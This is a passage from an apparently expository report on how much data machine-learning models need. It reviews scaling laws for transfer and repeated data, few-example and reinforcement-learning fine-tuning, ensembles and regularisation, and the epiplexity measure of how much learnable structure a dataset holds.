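English was still a poor substitute for Python. Before fine-tuning, the larger models performed about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the English text. Some Python might have been hidden in that text, so Hernandez and colleagues added Python equal to another 0.3%. If hidden code had explained the result, this should have doubled the equivalent amount of Python. It rose 4.5 times, which suggests that most of the benefit came from English.

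Later work has changed the form of the law. The survey of scaling laws describes one version that adds a "pre-learned data size", D_l, to the usual learning curve for fine-tuning:

L = E + B / (D_l + D^β)

This is the ordinary power law when D_l is zero. When D_l is large, the curve starts low but is nearly flat at first, and the reducible loss halves only when D^β reaches D_l. A developer who tries a few small fine-tuning sets and sees no improvement may still be on the flat part of the curve.

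How far can more pretraining replace data from the task itself? Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took 15 snapshots of a language model with 2.8 billion parameters at different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned them on five datasets. The results fitted

L = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E

where p is the number of pretraining steps and f the amount of fine-tuning data. As p grows, the first term in the brackets vanishes and G remains. Barnett calls G the transfer gap, because only fine-tuning data can reduce the loss it causes.

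For biographies from an invented fictional universe, G was 2.57. After the full 143,000 steps of pretraining, the other term in the brackets was about 0.05, so unlimited further pretraining would remove only 2% of the reducible loss. For recent mathematics papers, G was 0.17 and further pretraining could still remove about 20%. The gap does not simply measure how unfamiliar the data are. The genome of a house cat had a smaller gap than the biographies, probably because a language model can find little structure to learn in it. Barnett tested only one model size, and larger models may have smaller gaps.

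The constants do not carry over between fields either. Li, Bonassi and colleagues fitted the 2021 formula to heart recordings in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026). On three tasks close to the pretraining task, *a* was between 1.78 and 2.59. When *a* is above 1, pretraining multiplies the value of each recording by more as recordings accumulate, the reverse of the Python result. For detecting structural heart disease, which is further from the pretraining task, *a* was 0.42. Larger models also saved relatively less data, not more. Pretraining reduced the data needed on all six tasks, but nobody could have predicted by how much from the Python experiments.

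Pretraining can do harm when data for the new task are plentiful. Hernandez and colleagues found that, with more than 100 million characters of Python to train on, their smallest models (about a million parameters) performed worse if they had been pretrained than if they were trained from scratch. They called this ossification. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes a related problem in modern models. As pretraining continues, the base model keeps improving, but small changes to its parameters do more damage. Past some point, this damage outweighs the improvement, and more pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse.

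### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples, or on one

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Meta language model on only 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers. Human judges rated its answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues argued that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to present that knowledge.

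Two projects in 2025 extended this to difficult mathematics, both starting from Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 problems with written-out reasoning. Their model solved 50% of the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam, and about 57% when they made it reason for longer. Training on the full pool of 59,000 problems gave 53%. *LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on the same exam from 817 examples, and 94.8% on MATH, a larger collection of competition problems, far better than earlier models fine-tuned on about 100 times as many examples. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so differences of a few points mean little.

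*LIMO* proposes that the examples draw out abilities the model already has. On this view, the number of examples needed depends on how much the model knows and how well the examples get it to use that knowledge, and much less on how hard the task is. *LIMO* tests this by giving the same examples to Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size that learned less in pretraining. After the same fine-tuning, it solved only about 10% of the AIME problems.

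Reinforcement learning can work with even less data. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained a mathematics model of 1.5 billion parameters this way on a single problem. The model's score on 500 problems from MATH rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved answers in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially written problem combining several subjects worked even better.

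A single problem can't contain all the mathematics and chemistry in the test. Training the model only to give its answers in the expected format, which involves no mathematics, produced 29.0 of the 37.6 points of improvement in the 2025 experiment.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and gave rewards at random. A related Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still gained 21.4 points on the same 500 problems, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, which had different pretraining.

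This is good evidence that very small datasets mostly draw out abilities the model already has. Reinforcement learning may still add something at some scale. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) finds that it leads to a few decisions the base model would not make, and a few decisions can determine whether a long argument succeeds. A developer cannot take 817 examples as the data requirement for competition mathematics, because the model trained on them had already been pretrained on 18 trillion tokens.

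### Training on moving patterns before text

If pretraining teaches general skills such as finding a rule in the context, the data might not need to be about any particular subject. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, using artificial patterns on a 12 by 12 grid. Each cell takes one of ten states, and a small network with random parameters computes the cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Every training sequence follows a different rule, so a model can predict the next grid well only if it infers the rule from the earlier grids.

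Lee and colleagues trained language models on 164 million tokens of these patterns and then on ordinary text. These models had a 5% lower perplexity than models first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text, and reached the same perplexity 1.4 times as fast. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a 5% reduction lowers the loss by about 0.05. After training on the patterns alone, the models had 22 times as many induction-type attention units as untrained models. Resetting the attention parameters before training on text removed most of the benefit.

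This looked like a way to replace text with data that a computer can generate without limit. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and at first found a similar gain of 5.4%. They then reduced the size of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. This improved the model trained without the pattern stage by 9.0%, and adding the pattern stage then made no difference. In the original comparison, the patterns had apparently helped only by making up for poor starting values.

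In further experiments, Stern and colleagues first tested whether the patterns help when they are added to a fixed amount of text, with extra computation to process them. They helped with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but not with 1 billion.

In these runs, spending part of a fixed computing budget on the patterns never worked better than spending all of it on text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. The models also lost the ability to predict the patterns as soon as training switched to text. Mixing patterns into every batch prevented this forgetting but did not significantly improve the loss on text.

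Stern and colleagues tested models of up to 881 million parameters. Lee and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion and found that the gain on one text collection grew with model size, so larger models may still benefit. On current evidence, though, a developer should consider the pattern stage only when they have very little text but enough computation.

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, studied the opposite case, in which text helps a model learn something other than text. They removed all digits and mathematical symbols from a text collection, apart from common dates and times, and trained a model with 124 million parameters on the rest. They then taught it sums that did not involve zero as a number. Neither this model nor one without any language training could handle zero without examples, but the model with language training needed about half as many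 examples to learn it as the other did, in a range of tens to hundreds.

### Learning a new puzzle from a few examples

ARC-AGI, a series of tests begun by the researcher François Chollet, measures how well a system learns from very few examples. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. Since each puzzle has its own rule, memorised answers help little.

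Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained a network with 7 million parameters on about a thousand puzzles. The network improves a draft answer by repeatedly running the same few layers. It solved 45% of the puzzles in a public set of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2, more than several language models with many thousands of times as many parameters.

However, the training program made up to 1,000 variants of each of the thousand puzzles by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping colours. The training set also included the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not their answers. Known symmetries and extra training on the test's own examples gave the model much of what a large model gets from pretraining.

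Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 by treating the grids as images. Their vision transformer had built-in assumptions about two-dimensional space but no pretraining on text or photographs. They trained it on the grids, including shifted and resized versions, and then trained it further on the examples of each new puzzle before it answered. Success on ARC, a test designed to measure abstract reasoning, thus depends heavily on knowing how shapes behave.

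ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover both the goal and the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026 in a paper of the same name. At the time, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored less than 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard set-up, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

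The models now learn an unfamiliar game from a small amount of play, which almost none could do eight months earlier. The companies do not publish their full training data, so outsiders do not know how much earlier training this took. Some of that training may have been on similar games. People also draw on a great deal of earlier learning when they play a new game.

### Counting data that a model inherits

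A fair count has to include both the new data for a task and the earlier data that made so few new examples sufficient. Suppose pretraining takes P units of data and serves m tasks, each of which then needs f units instead of the s it would need from scratch. The average per task is P/m + f, and pretraining lowers the total once

m > P / (s − f)

For the brain recordings, P is 300 hours, s is 50 hours and f is 1 hour. The right-hand side is 6.1, so pretraining reduces the total data needed when there are at least seven people. With 100 people, the average is four hours per person. In the Python example, pretraining on 24 billion characters of English saved about 300 million characters of Python, so it would take about 80 such tasks to save as much data as pretraining used.

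This calculation treats all data as equally valuable, which they seldom are. An hour of unlabelled recordings from a volunteer is much easier to get than an hour of labelled recordings from a paralysed patient. Listing the two amounts separately, with the kind of data in each, is therefore more informative. If a model learned from another model's outputs, the other model's training data belong on the list as well.

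Measuring the benefit of pretraining also requires a strong baseline trained from scratch. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares two methods by fitting a learning curve for a reference method, estimating how much data the reference would need to match each of them, and dividing one amount by the other. This ratio is only as reliable as the training runs behind it. The gain from cellular automata disappeared when Stern and colleagues gave the model without them a better starting point, and a poorly tuned baseline can exaggerate the benefit of any kind of pretraining in the same way.

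A hospital that can download MEG-XL has to plan for about one hour of labelled recordings per patient, but a group without access to a pretrained model first has to find the 300 hours of recordings for pretraining.

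## Using more computation to get by with less data

A group that can find neither more data nor a suitable pretrained model can still use more computation on the data it has. It can train a larger model, make more passes through the same examples, or train several models and combine their predictions. Developers of language models are increasingly interested in these methods. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by 3% each year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year.

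### How far a larger model can replace new data

The formula behind the Chinchilla fits, known as the Chinchilla law, adds a term for model size to the learning curve:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

The model term, A·N^(−α), is the loss from having too few parameters. The data term, B·D^(−β), is the same as before. E is now only the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data.

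Training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Making the model 1% larger lowers the model term by about α percent of its value. Training on 1% fewer tokens raises the data term by about β percent of its value. At the best split of the budget, called the compute-optimal point, the two changes cancel:

α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β)

The model term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term.

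An infinitely large model has no model term. It reaches the same loss as the compute-optimal model even if its data term is larger by a factor of 1 + β/α. Dividing the data by k multiplies the data term by k^β, so the infinitely large model needs less data by a factor of

k = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The value of k is about 8.5 with the original Chinchilla exponents (α = 0.34, β = 0.28) and about 7 with the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues (α = 0.35, β = 0.37).

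The computation needed rises steeply as the data are reduced toward that limit. On the corrected fit, halving the data requires a model 2.5 times as large and 26% more computation. Cutting the data to a quarter requires a model 17 times as large and 4.3 times the computation, and cutting them to a sixth requires a model about 450 times as large and 75 times the computation. The human brain may be a natural example of a very large model trained on little data, since it has far more connections than the number of words a child hears.

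This calculation assumes that every token is new and that the law still holds for models far larger than anyone would normally train on so little text. Both assumptions fail for a developer who has run out of data.

### What happens when a model trains on the same text again

Developers with a fixed dataset usually make several passes through it. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published the first widely used rule for how much this helps. They found that up to about four epochs, repeated text is nearly as good as new text, and that its value then declines. Their formula replaces D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data:

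D_eff = U·(1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With R* at 15, close to the fitted value, four passes over the same text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7U unique tokens, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16U.

A model that has seen the same passages often enough starts to memorise them, and its loss on new text rises. The formula doesn't account for this, since in it more passes never make the model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and left most runs in which it happened out of their fit, as Kim and colleagues point out.

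Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept those runs in. They trained hundreds of language models with up to a billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. Their simplest formula treats repeated tokens as new ones in the Chinchilla law and then adds a penalty for overfitting:

P·R·N/U

Doubling the model's size or halving the amount of unique data doubles the penalty. A more flexible version fits even better, and in that version each additional pass over the data does more damage than the previous one.

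The penalty changes the best choice of model size and number of passes over the data. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the plain Chinchilla law recommends 700 million parameters and 10 passes. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gives 950 million and 7 passes, and the new formula gives 2.2 billion and 3 passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained all three models and measured perplexities of 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7 (lower is better). Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models and more passes, and Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to constants that the 2023 work borrowed from the Chinchilla experiments. After they refitted those constants to the 2023 runs, the two analyses agreed.

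Repetition also has limited value outside language. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) studies models that identify which particle produced a spray of debris in a collider. Repeating the data lowered the learning curve by a bounded amount and left its exponent about the same.

### A law in which model size and data interact

The Chinchilla law has a second fault, which appears even when a developer stops training before the model overfits. The law adds a term for model size to a separate term for the amount of data, so it implies that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. But a small model may not have the capacity to learn as much from the extra text.

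Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four datasets of 100 to 400 million tokens. For each of the 20 combinations they searched for the best number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay. The gap in loss between the smaller and larger datasets grew with model size, where the Chinchilla law has it constant. Their alternative, SoftQ, lets the two terms interact:

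L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

If the model is small, the first term in the brackets dominates and more data barely change the loss. If it is very large, the second term dominates and only more data lower the loss. The constant ρ sets how abrupt the transition between the two cases is.

SoftQ fits much better than the Chinchilla law, though both have five fitted constants. Fitted only to the three smaller datasets, SoftQ predicted the losses on 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. Its error on the separate experiments of Kim and colleagues was also about a fifth of the Chinchilla law's. The factor of 7 or 8.5 from the infinite-model calculation is therefore only a rough guide. How much data a large model saves depends on how much data there is and on whether the developer can keep the model from memorising them.

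### Strong weight decay

Regularisation is any training rule that discourages memorisation. The most common form, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Training on a pattern that recurs across many documents repeatedly moves the parameters in the same direction, which offsets the shrinking. What the model learns from a quirk of a single passage tends to fade, because it is reinforced only when the model trains on that passage again.

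Language models are usually trained with a weight decay of 0.1, which shrinks each parameter by 0.01% per step at a learning rate of 0.001. Kim and colleagues showed that this is far too weak when data are scarce. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text and first followed standard practice, tuning the number of passes over the data and the size of the model. Too many passes made the loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with this approach was about 3.75.

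They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each model size. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the norm. With it, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would thus reach 3.43. Standard practice would need 2.29 times as much data to get there. Little of this depends on extrapolation, since the 1.4-billion-parameter model that Kim and colleagues actually trained was already 2.09 times more data-efficient than the standard approach.

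Strong weight decay helps only when the model repeats its data. Lovelace and colleagues compared weight decay values of 0.1 and 1.0. The higher value reduced the overfitting penalty P by about 70% but gave a higher loss after a single pass at every budget. With 250 million unique tokens, they calculated that the higher value would be better above about 3 × 10^18 operations. At 10^19 operations, it lowered the perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

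### Several models instead of one large one

A developer can also train several models on the same data, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples, and average their predictions. This group of models is called an ensemble. Kim and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities their models assigned to each possible next token.

With 300 million parameters per model, the loss approached 3.34 as the number of models grew, compared with 3.43 for a single infinitely large model. Three of the small models were enough to get below 3.43, and two did better than one model of 600 million parameters. Kim and colleagues explain this with a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. If several different clues each suffice to predict an answer, a single model tends to learn only one of them, while independently trained models learn different ones by chance.

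The best settings for a single model were not the best for a member of an ensemble. Members should overfit a little, since averaging cancels much of what each has wrongly memorised. Doubling the number of passes and halving the weight decay lowered the limit from 3.34 to 3.27. Kim and colleagues estimated a limit of 3.17 as both the number and the size of the models go to infinity, which standard practice would need 5.17 times as much data to match. That estimate rests on power laws fitted to the limits of other power laws. The largest ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved a factor of 3.75 without extrapolation.

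An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as a single one. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, avoids most of this extra computation. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without any prompt, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained in the ordinary way, so distillation preserved 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even distilling a single 300-million-parameter model into a new one of the same design lowered the loss to about 3.43. Like synthetic documents made by rewording a fixed corpus, the generated text contains no facts beyond those in the original tokens. Both methods use more computation to learn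 more from the same text.

### Hiding words, and the supposed advantage of diffusion models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion language model instead learns to predict hidden tokens from the rest of the passage. The training program hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all, and hides different ones on every pass, so the model gets a different exercise each time it sees the same passage.

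In 2025, two groups reported that diffusion models beat autoregressive ones when both train repeatedly on a small dataset. This suggested that a different training objective could reduce the amount of data needed. But both groups used the standard weight decay of 0.1, which lets an autoregressive model overfit badly.

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens. With models of 257 million parameters and the standard weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive one 3.88, in line with the earlier reports. With strong weight decay, the autoregressive model's loss fell to 3.42 and the diffusion model's to 3.48. Results at two other sizes were similarly close. The loss measured for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss, so the diffusion model may not be worse. Xu and colleagues also tuned the weight decay only for the autoregressive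 model and reused it for diffusion. Still, most of the reported advantage came from weak regularisation of the autoregressive model.

Hiding tokens helps a little when added to strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models on two versions of each passage, one intact and one with random tokens hidden, and added the two losses. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. The loss fell by only about 0.006 for the smallest model, which has less capacity to memorise. By the SoftQ law, the method has about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much unique data. It roughly doubles the computation in each training step, so it makes sense only where computation is plentiful.

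### Smaller batches, and the price of each saving

A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that using large batches is a mistake when data are scarce. Developers normally choose large batches because they let many chips work in parallel.

Min trained models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes over the data for each batch size. The best batch held 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, while public models of similar size have used 512 to 2,048 sequences. For the largest model, going from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the number of useful passes from 8 to 20. A small batch gives a noisier estimate of which way to adjust the parameters, and the noise probably acts as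 regularisation. With batches this small, a weight decay of 0.3 was enough, so the 30-fold increase in weight decay that Kim and colleagues needed with a fifth as much data is not a general rule.

Cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass, sharing one table of parameters between the model's input and output, and applying weight decay to that table lowered the loss further, to 2.946 after 32 passes.

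Min's experiments also show how much extra computation it took to use less data. With the best batch size, 20 passes over one billion tokens gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model the same loss as training on 6 to 8 billion different tokens. The repeated run processed 20 billion tokens in total, so it used 2.5 to 3.3 times as much computation. On average, each halving of the unique data multiplied the computation by about 1.4 to 1.6. Most of the increase came from the later halvings. The first ones added almost none, since four passes over a quarter of the text take the same computation as one pass over all of it and work nearly as well.

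These figures apply to a model of fixed size, compared with a run that used equally small batches. Compared with a run on new data that used large batches, the same 20 passes were equivalent to about 16 billion tokens. As with pretraining, the saving looks larger against a weaker baseline.

Time can be a harder limit than the number of operations. Smaller batches mean more adjustments, and each has to wait for the one before. Min fitted the results and extrapolated them to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens. The model would make 214 passes and need about 340 million adjustments, which would take 22.6 years on about 6,100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Large companies already use several times that many chips, but adding more does not shorten the work in proportion. In Min's simulations, eight times as many chips made each adjustment at most 3.75 times faster, which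 would still leave about six years of training. Min calls the example illustrative because it lies far outside the measured range. A developer with a deadline would use larger batches and fewer passes, and give up part of the saving.

### A hundred million tokens and no limit on computation

In Slowrun, an open challenge from the company Q Labs, participants train models on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on computation or time, and the lowest loss on new text wins. The organisers convert each loss into an equivalent amount of data by comparing it with the losses of nanochat, a reference series of models trained on up to 2 billion tokens.

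Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, describe a method that matched the result of training on 12.9 times as much data. They raise and lower the learning rate in cycles of two passes through the data and save a copy of the model at the end of each cycle, rather than training each member of an ensemble from scratch. The high learning rate moves the model away from its current solution, and the low one lets it settle into another. After the first eight cycles, each new copy also learns to match the probabilities of the copy before it. They use a small amount of separate text to set each copy's weight in the average.

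The table shows how the data saving changes from the first pass to the last for a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The equivalent data for one and four passes come from applying the Slowrun conversion to the losses that Mandal and colleagues report.

| Training on 100 million tokens | Total passes | Loss | Equivalent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary training | 1 | 3.802 | 2.3 times |
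| One model, ordinary training | 4 | 3.365 | 4.0 times |
| q0 | about 56 | 3.048 | 10 times |
| Eight independent models, averaged | 256 | 3.048 | 10 times |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | 12 times |
| q0 | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 times |

The first row shows that a factor of 2.3 comes from a better model and better training settings than those of the reference series at this size, not from repetition. The 12.9 for q0 and the 5.17 for Kim and colleagues therefore have different baselines, so the larger number does not prove that the method is better.

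In the last rows, going from the equivalent of 12 times the data to 12.9 times took almost four times as many passes. The 960 passes process 96 billion tokens, about 75 times as many as the reference series would need for the same loss. Each token also takes more computation than usual because the model runs ten of its layers five times. The best 256-pass result averages 128 saved copies, all of which have to run for every prediction. Eight copies are enough to match the independently trained ensemble after about 67 passes. Mandal and colleagues expect that distillation could compress the ensemble into one model, but did not try it.

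### From a billion tokens to ten trillion

All these experiments used between 50 million and 6 billion unique tokens, while leading language models train on trillions. Predicting whether the savings carry over to that scale requires extrapolating the learning curves by a factor of a thousand or more.

Kim and colleagues are optimistic that the saving would persist with more data. They repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a learning curve to each method. The exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors between 1.89 and 1.96. With curves this similar, a fivefold saving at 200 million tokens would remain about fivefold at 10 trillion.

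Four points per curve are thin support for this, and the SoftQ fit gives a very different picture of the same kind of web text. For an infinitely large model with strong weight decay, Xu and colleagues obtain

L = 0.306 + 2.249·U^(−0.125)

with U in billions of tokens. Halving the reducible loss would take 256 times the data on this curve and about 19 times on those of Kim and colleagues. The floors of 0.3 and 1.9 are too far apart for differences in set-up to explain. Too low a floor makes the exponent too low as well, the same distortion that Barkeshli and colleagues found in fits with no floor at all. SoftQ predicts losses well within and just beyond the range of its data, but neither fit is a safe basis for predictions about trillions of tokens.

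Even if the savings persist, the largest developers could not simply copy the method. Each of the five models in Kim and colleagues' best ensemble had seven parameters for every unique token. At that ratio, 10 trillion tokens would require five models of 70 trillion parameters each. But the experiments are already at the right scale for a developer with a billion tokens in a minority language or a specialised field.

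One test by Kim and colleagues comes close to that situation. They continued pretraining a small Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With the usual settings, its average score on three mathematics tests was 30.6%. Smaller batches raised this to 34.5%, repeated passes to 35.8%, and an ensemble of eight models to 40.6%. A single model trained with the usual settings on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. The saving would probably be smaller compared with a well-tuned model trained on the full dataset, because the full-dataset run did not use smaller batches, which alone added almost four points in the 4-billion-token run.

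## Measuring how informative a dataset is

How much a model can gain from extra passes and larger ensembles depends on how much there is to learn in the text. Formulas based on D or U don't account for this, because they count every token equally.

A language model can learn very different amounts from three files of a million characters each. If the first repeats one sentence, the model learns everything in it from a few repetitions. If the second consists of random characters, the model learns only that all characters are equally common, however long it trains. If the third shows an algorithm sorting thousands of lists, step by step, the model can keep lowering its loss for much longer as it works out how the algorithm compares and swaps items. What it learns may also help it sort lists that are not in the file.

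### Why the classical measures rate noise highest

Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory measures how unpredictable data are. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a certain outcome carries none. Entropy is the average number of bits per outcome. If the random file uses 96 different characters, each carries log₂ 96, or about 6.6 bits, and the whole file carries about 6.6 million bits. No other file with the same length and alphabet can carry more. The repeated sentence adds no information after its first appearance. The sorting file falls in between because only its starting lists are unpredictable.

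The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that prints the file and then stops, a definition that doesn't use probabilities. One line of code can print the repeated sentence, while printing the sorting file requires a program that contains the algorithm and the starting lists. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the random file can print it, so noise again scores highest.

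Neither measure limits how much computation the observer can use. A pseudorandom generator turns a short secret key into a long string that no practical test can distinguish from noise. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity because the generator and key are short, but a language model can learn no more from it than from true noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite error: AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules and training procedure are short, so by the classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing, although its parameters hold megabytes of information about good play.

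### The structure a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It starts from all programs that assign probabilities to possible datasets and finish within T steps of computation. For a dataset X, the best program P is the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to write down the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, which measures structure, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

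A pattern belongs in the best program only if it saves more bits than it takes to describe. A rule of grammar that takes 10,000 bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per token is worth including once there are more than 100,000 tokens. Larger datasets therefore usually have more epiplexity. For the random file, the best program gives every character a probability of 1/96, so almost all of the 6.6 million bits count as entropy. The repeated sentence has little epiplexity and little entropy, and the sorting file has the most structure.

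Finzi and colleagues showed why the limit on computation matters by training language models on cellular automata simpler than the grids that Lee and colleagues used for pretraining. Each automaton is a single row of black and white cells that changes according to one of 256 possible rules, all equally short. The models had to predict the row after 48 steps. Rule 15 produced a regular pattern that the models learned quickly, so both terms were low. Rule 30 produced what looked like noise, and the loss never fell. Rule 54 produced shapes that travel and collide. Its loss kept falling during training, and its epiplexity was by far the highest of the three.

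In another experiment with rule 54, more computation eventually lowered the epiplexity. Models with little computation did best by learning many regularities about the travelling shapes. Above a certain amount of computation, a model that worked through the steps one at a time did better, probably because it needed to learn only the short rule. Finzi and colleagues expect such a drop to be rare with natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure.

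### Two ways to estimate epiplexity

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so in practice the program is a trained neural network. The size of its parameter file is a poor estimate of how much it has learned, because a network with a billion parameters takes up gigabytes even if it was trained on only ten sentences.

The simpler estimate of how informative a dataset is uses the loss curve of a training run. At each step, researchers measure the model's loss on new data before it trains on them, subtract the final loss, and add up the differences. The sum is the area between the curve and its final level. Random data leave the curve flat, so the area is close to zero. Repeated text makes the loss drop at once, so the area is also small. The area is large only when the loss falls substantially over many steps.

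For a very large model whose loss follows the usual learning curve, the area is

S = (β / (1 − β))·B·D^(1−β)

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. With the corrected Chinchilla values (B = 2,085 and β = 0.366), a trillion tokens of text contain about 70 billion bits of structure, or 8.8 gigabytes. The original Chinchilla values give 11 gigabytes. The time-bounded entropy of the same text is about 340 gigabytes, so only 2.5% of the total is structure.

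When D is large, a smaller β gives a larger S. A model is therefore still learning from a dataset rich in structure after billions of tokens. High epiplexity means that there is a lot to learn, but a few examples may not be enough to learn it.

The area is a rough estimate because it is the difference between two quantities that can each be too high. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more rigorous method that uses two models. A teacher trains on the real data, while a student trains only on text that it generates itself. At each step, the student proposes many batches of text and the teacher selects one, so that the selected batches follow the teacher's probabilities. Anyone with the student's starting values can regenerate the proposals, so a list of which batch the teacher selected at each step completely describes the trained student.

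The number of bits needed to record each selection is close to the divergence between the two models:

Σ q·log₂(q/p)

Here q is the teacher's probability for an outcome, p is the student's, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If both models assign a 50% probability to a coin landing heads, the divergence is zero, so noise adds nothing to the description. If the teacher has learned that the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the student still assigns 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits per toss. Adding up the divergence over the training run gives the estimate of epiplexity.

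This method typically takes two to ten times as long as ordinary training, whereas the area can be calculated from an existing loss curve. Finzi and colleagues found that the two measures mostly rank datasets in the same order, but the area is usually several times larger than the other measure. The estimate of 8.8 gigabytes is therefore probably too high.

The short descriptions also improve guarantees based on compressing a model. For a network with 247 million parameters trained on web text one character at a time, Qiu and colleagues could guarantee that its loss on new text would be at most 0.26 above its training loss. They also found that larger models had shorter descriptions than smaller ones at the same loss, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much a model has taken from its data.

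### Text, images and the order of the data

Qiu and colleagues compared four datasets of 5 billion tokens each. Random and repeated strings had almost no learnable structure, images had a substantial amount, and text had the most. In similar experiments by Finzi and colleagues, web text had the most learnable structure, followed by records of chess games and then small photographs. The photographs had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. The difference in learnable structure may help explain why pretraining on text improves performance on many other tasks, while pretraining on images usually does not.

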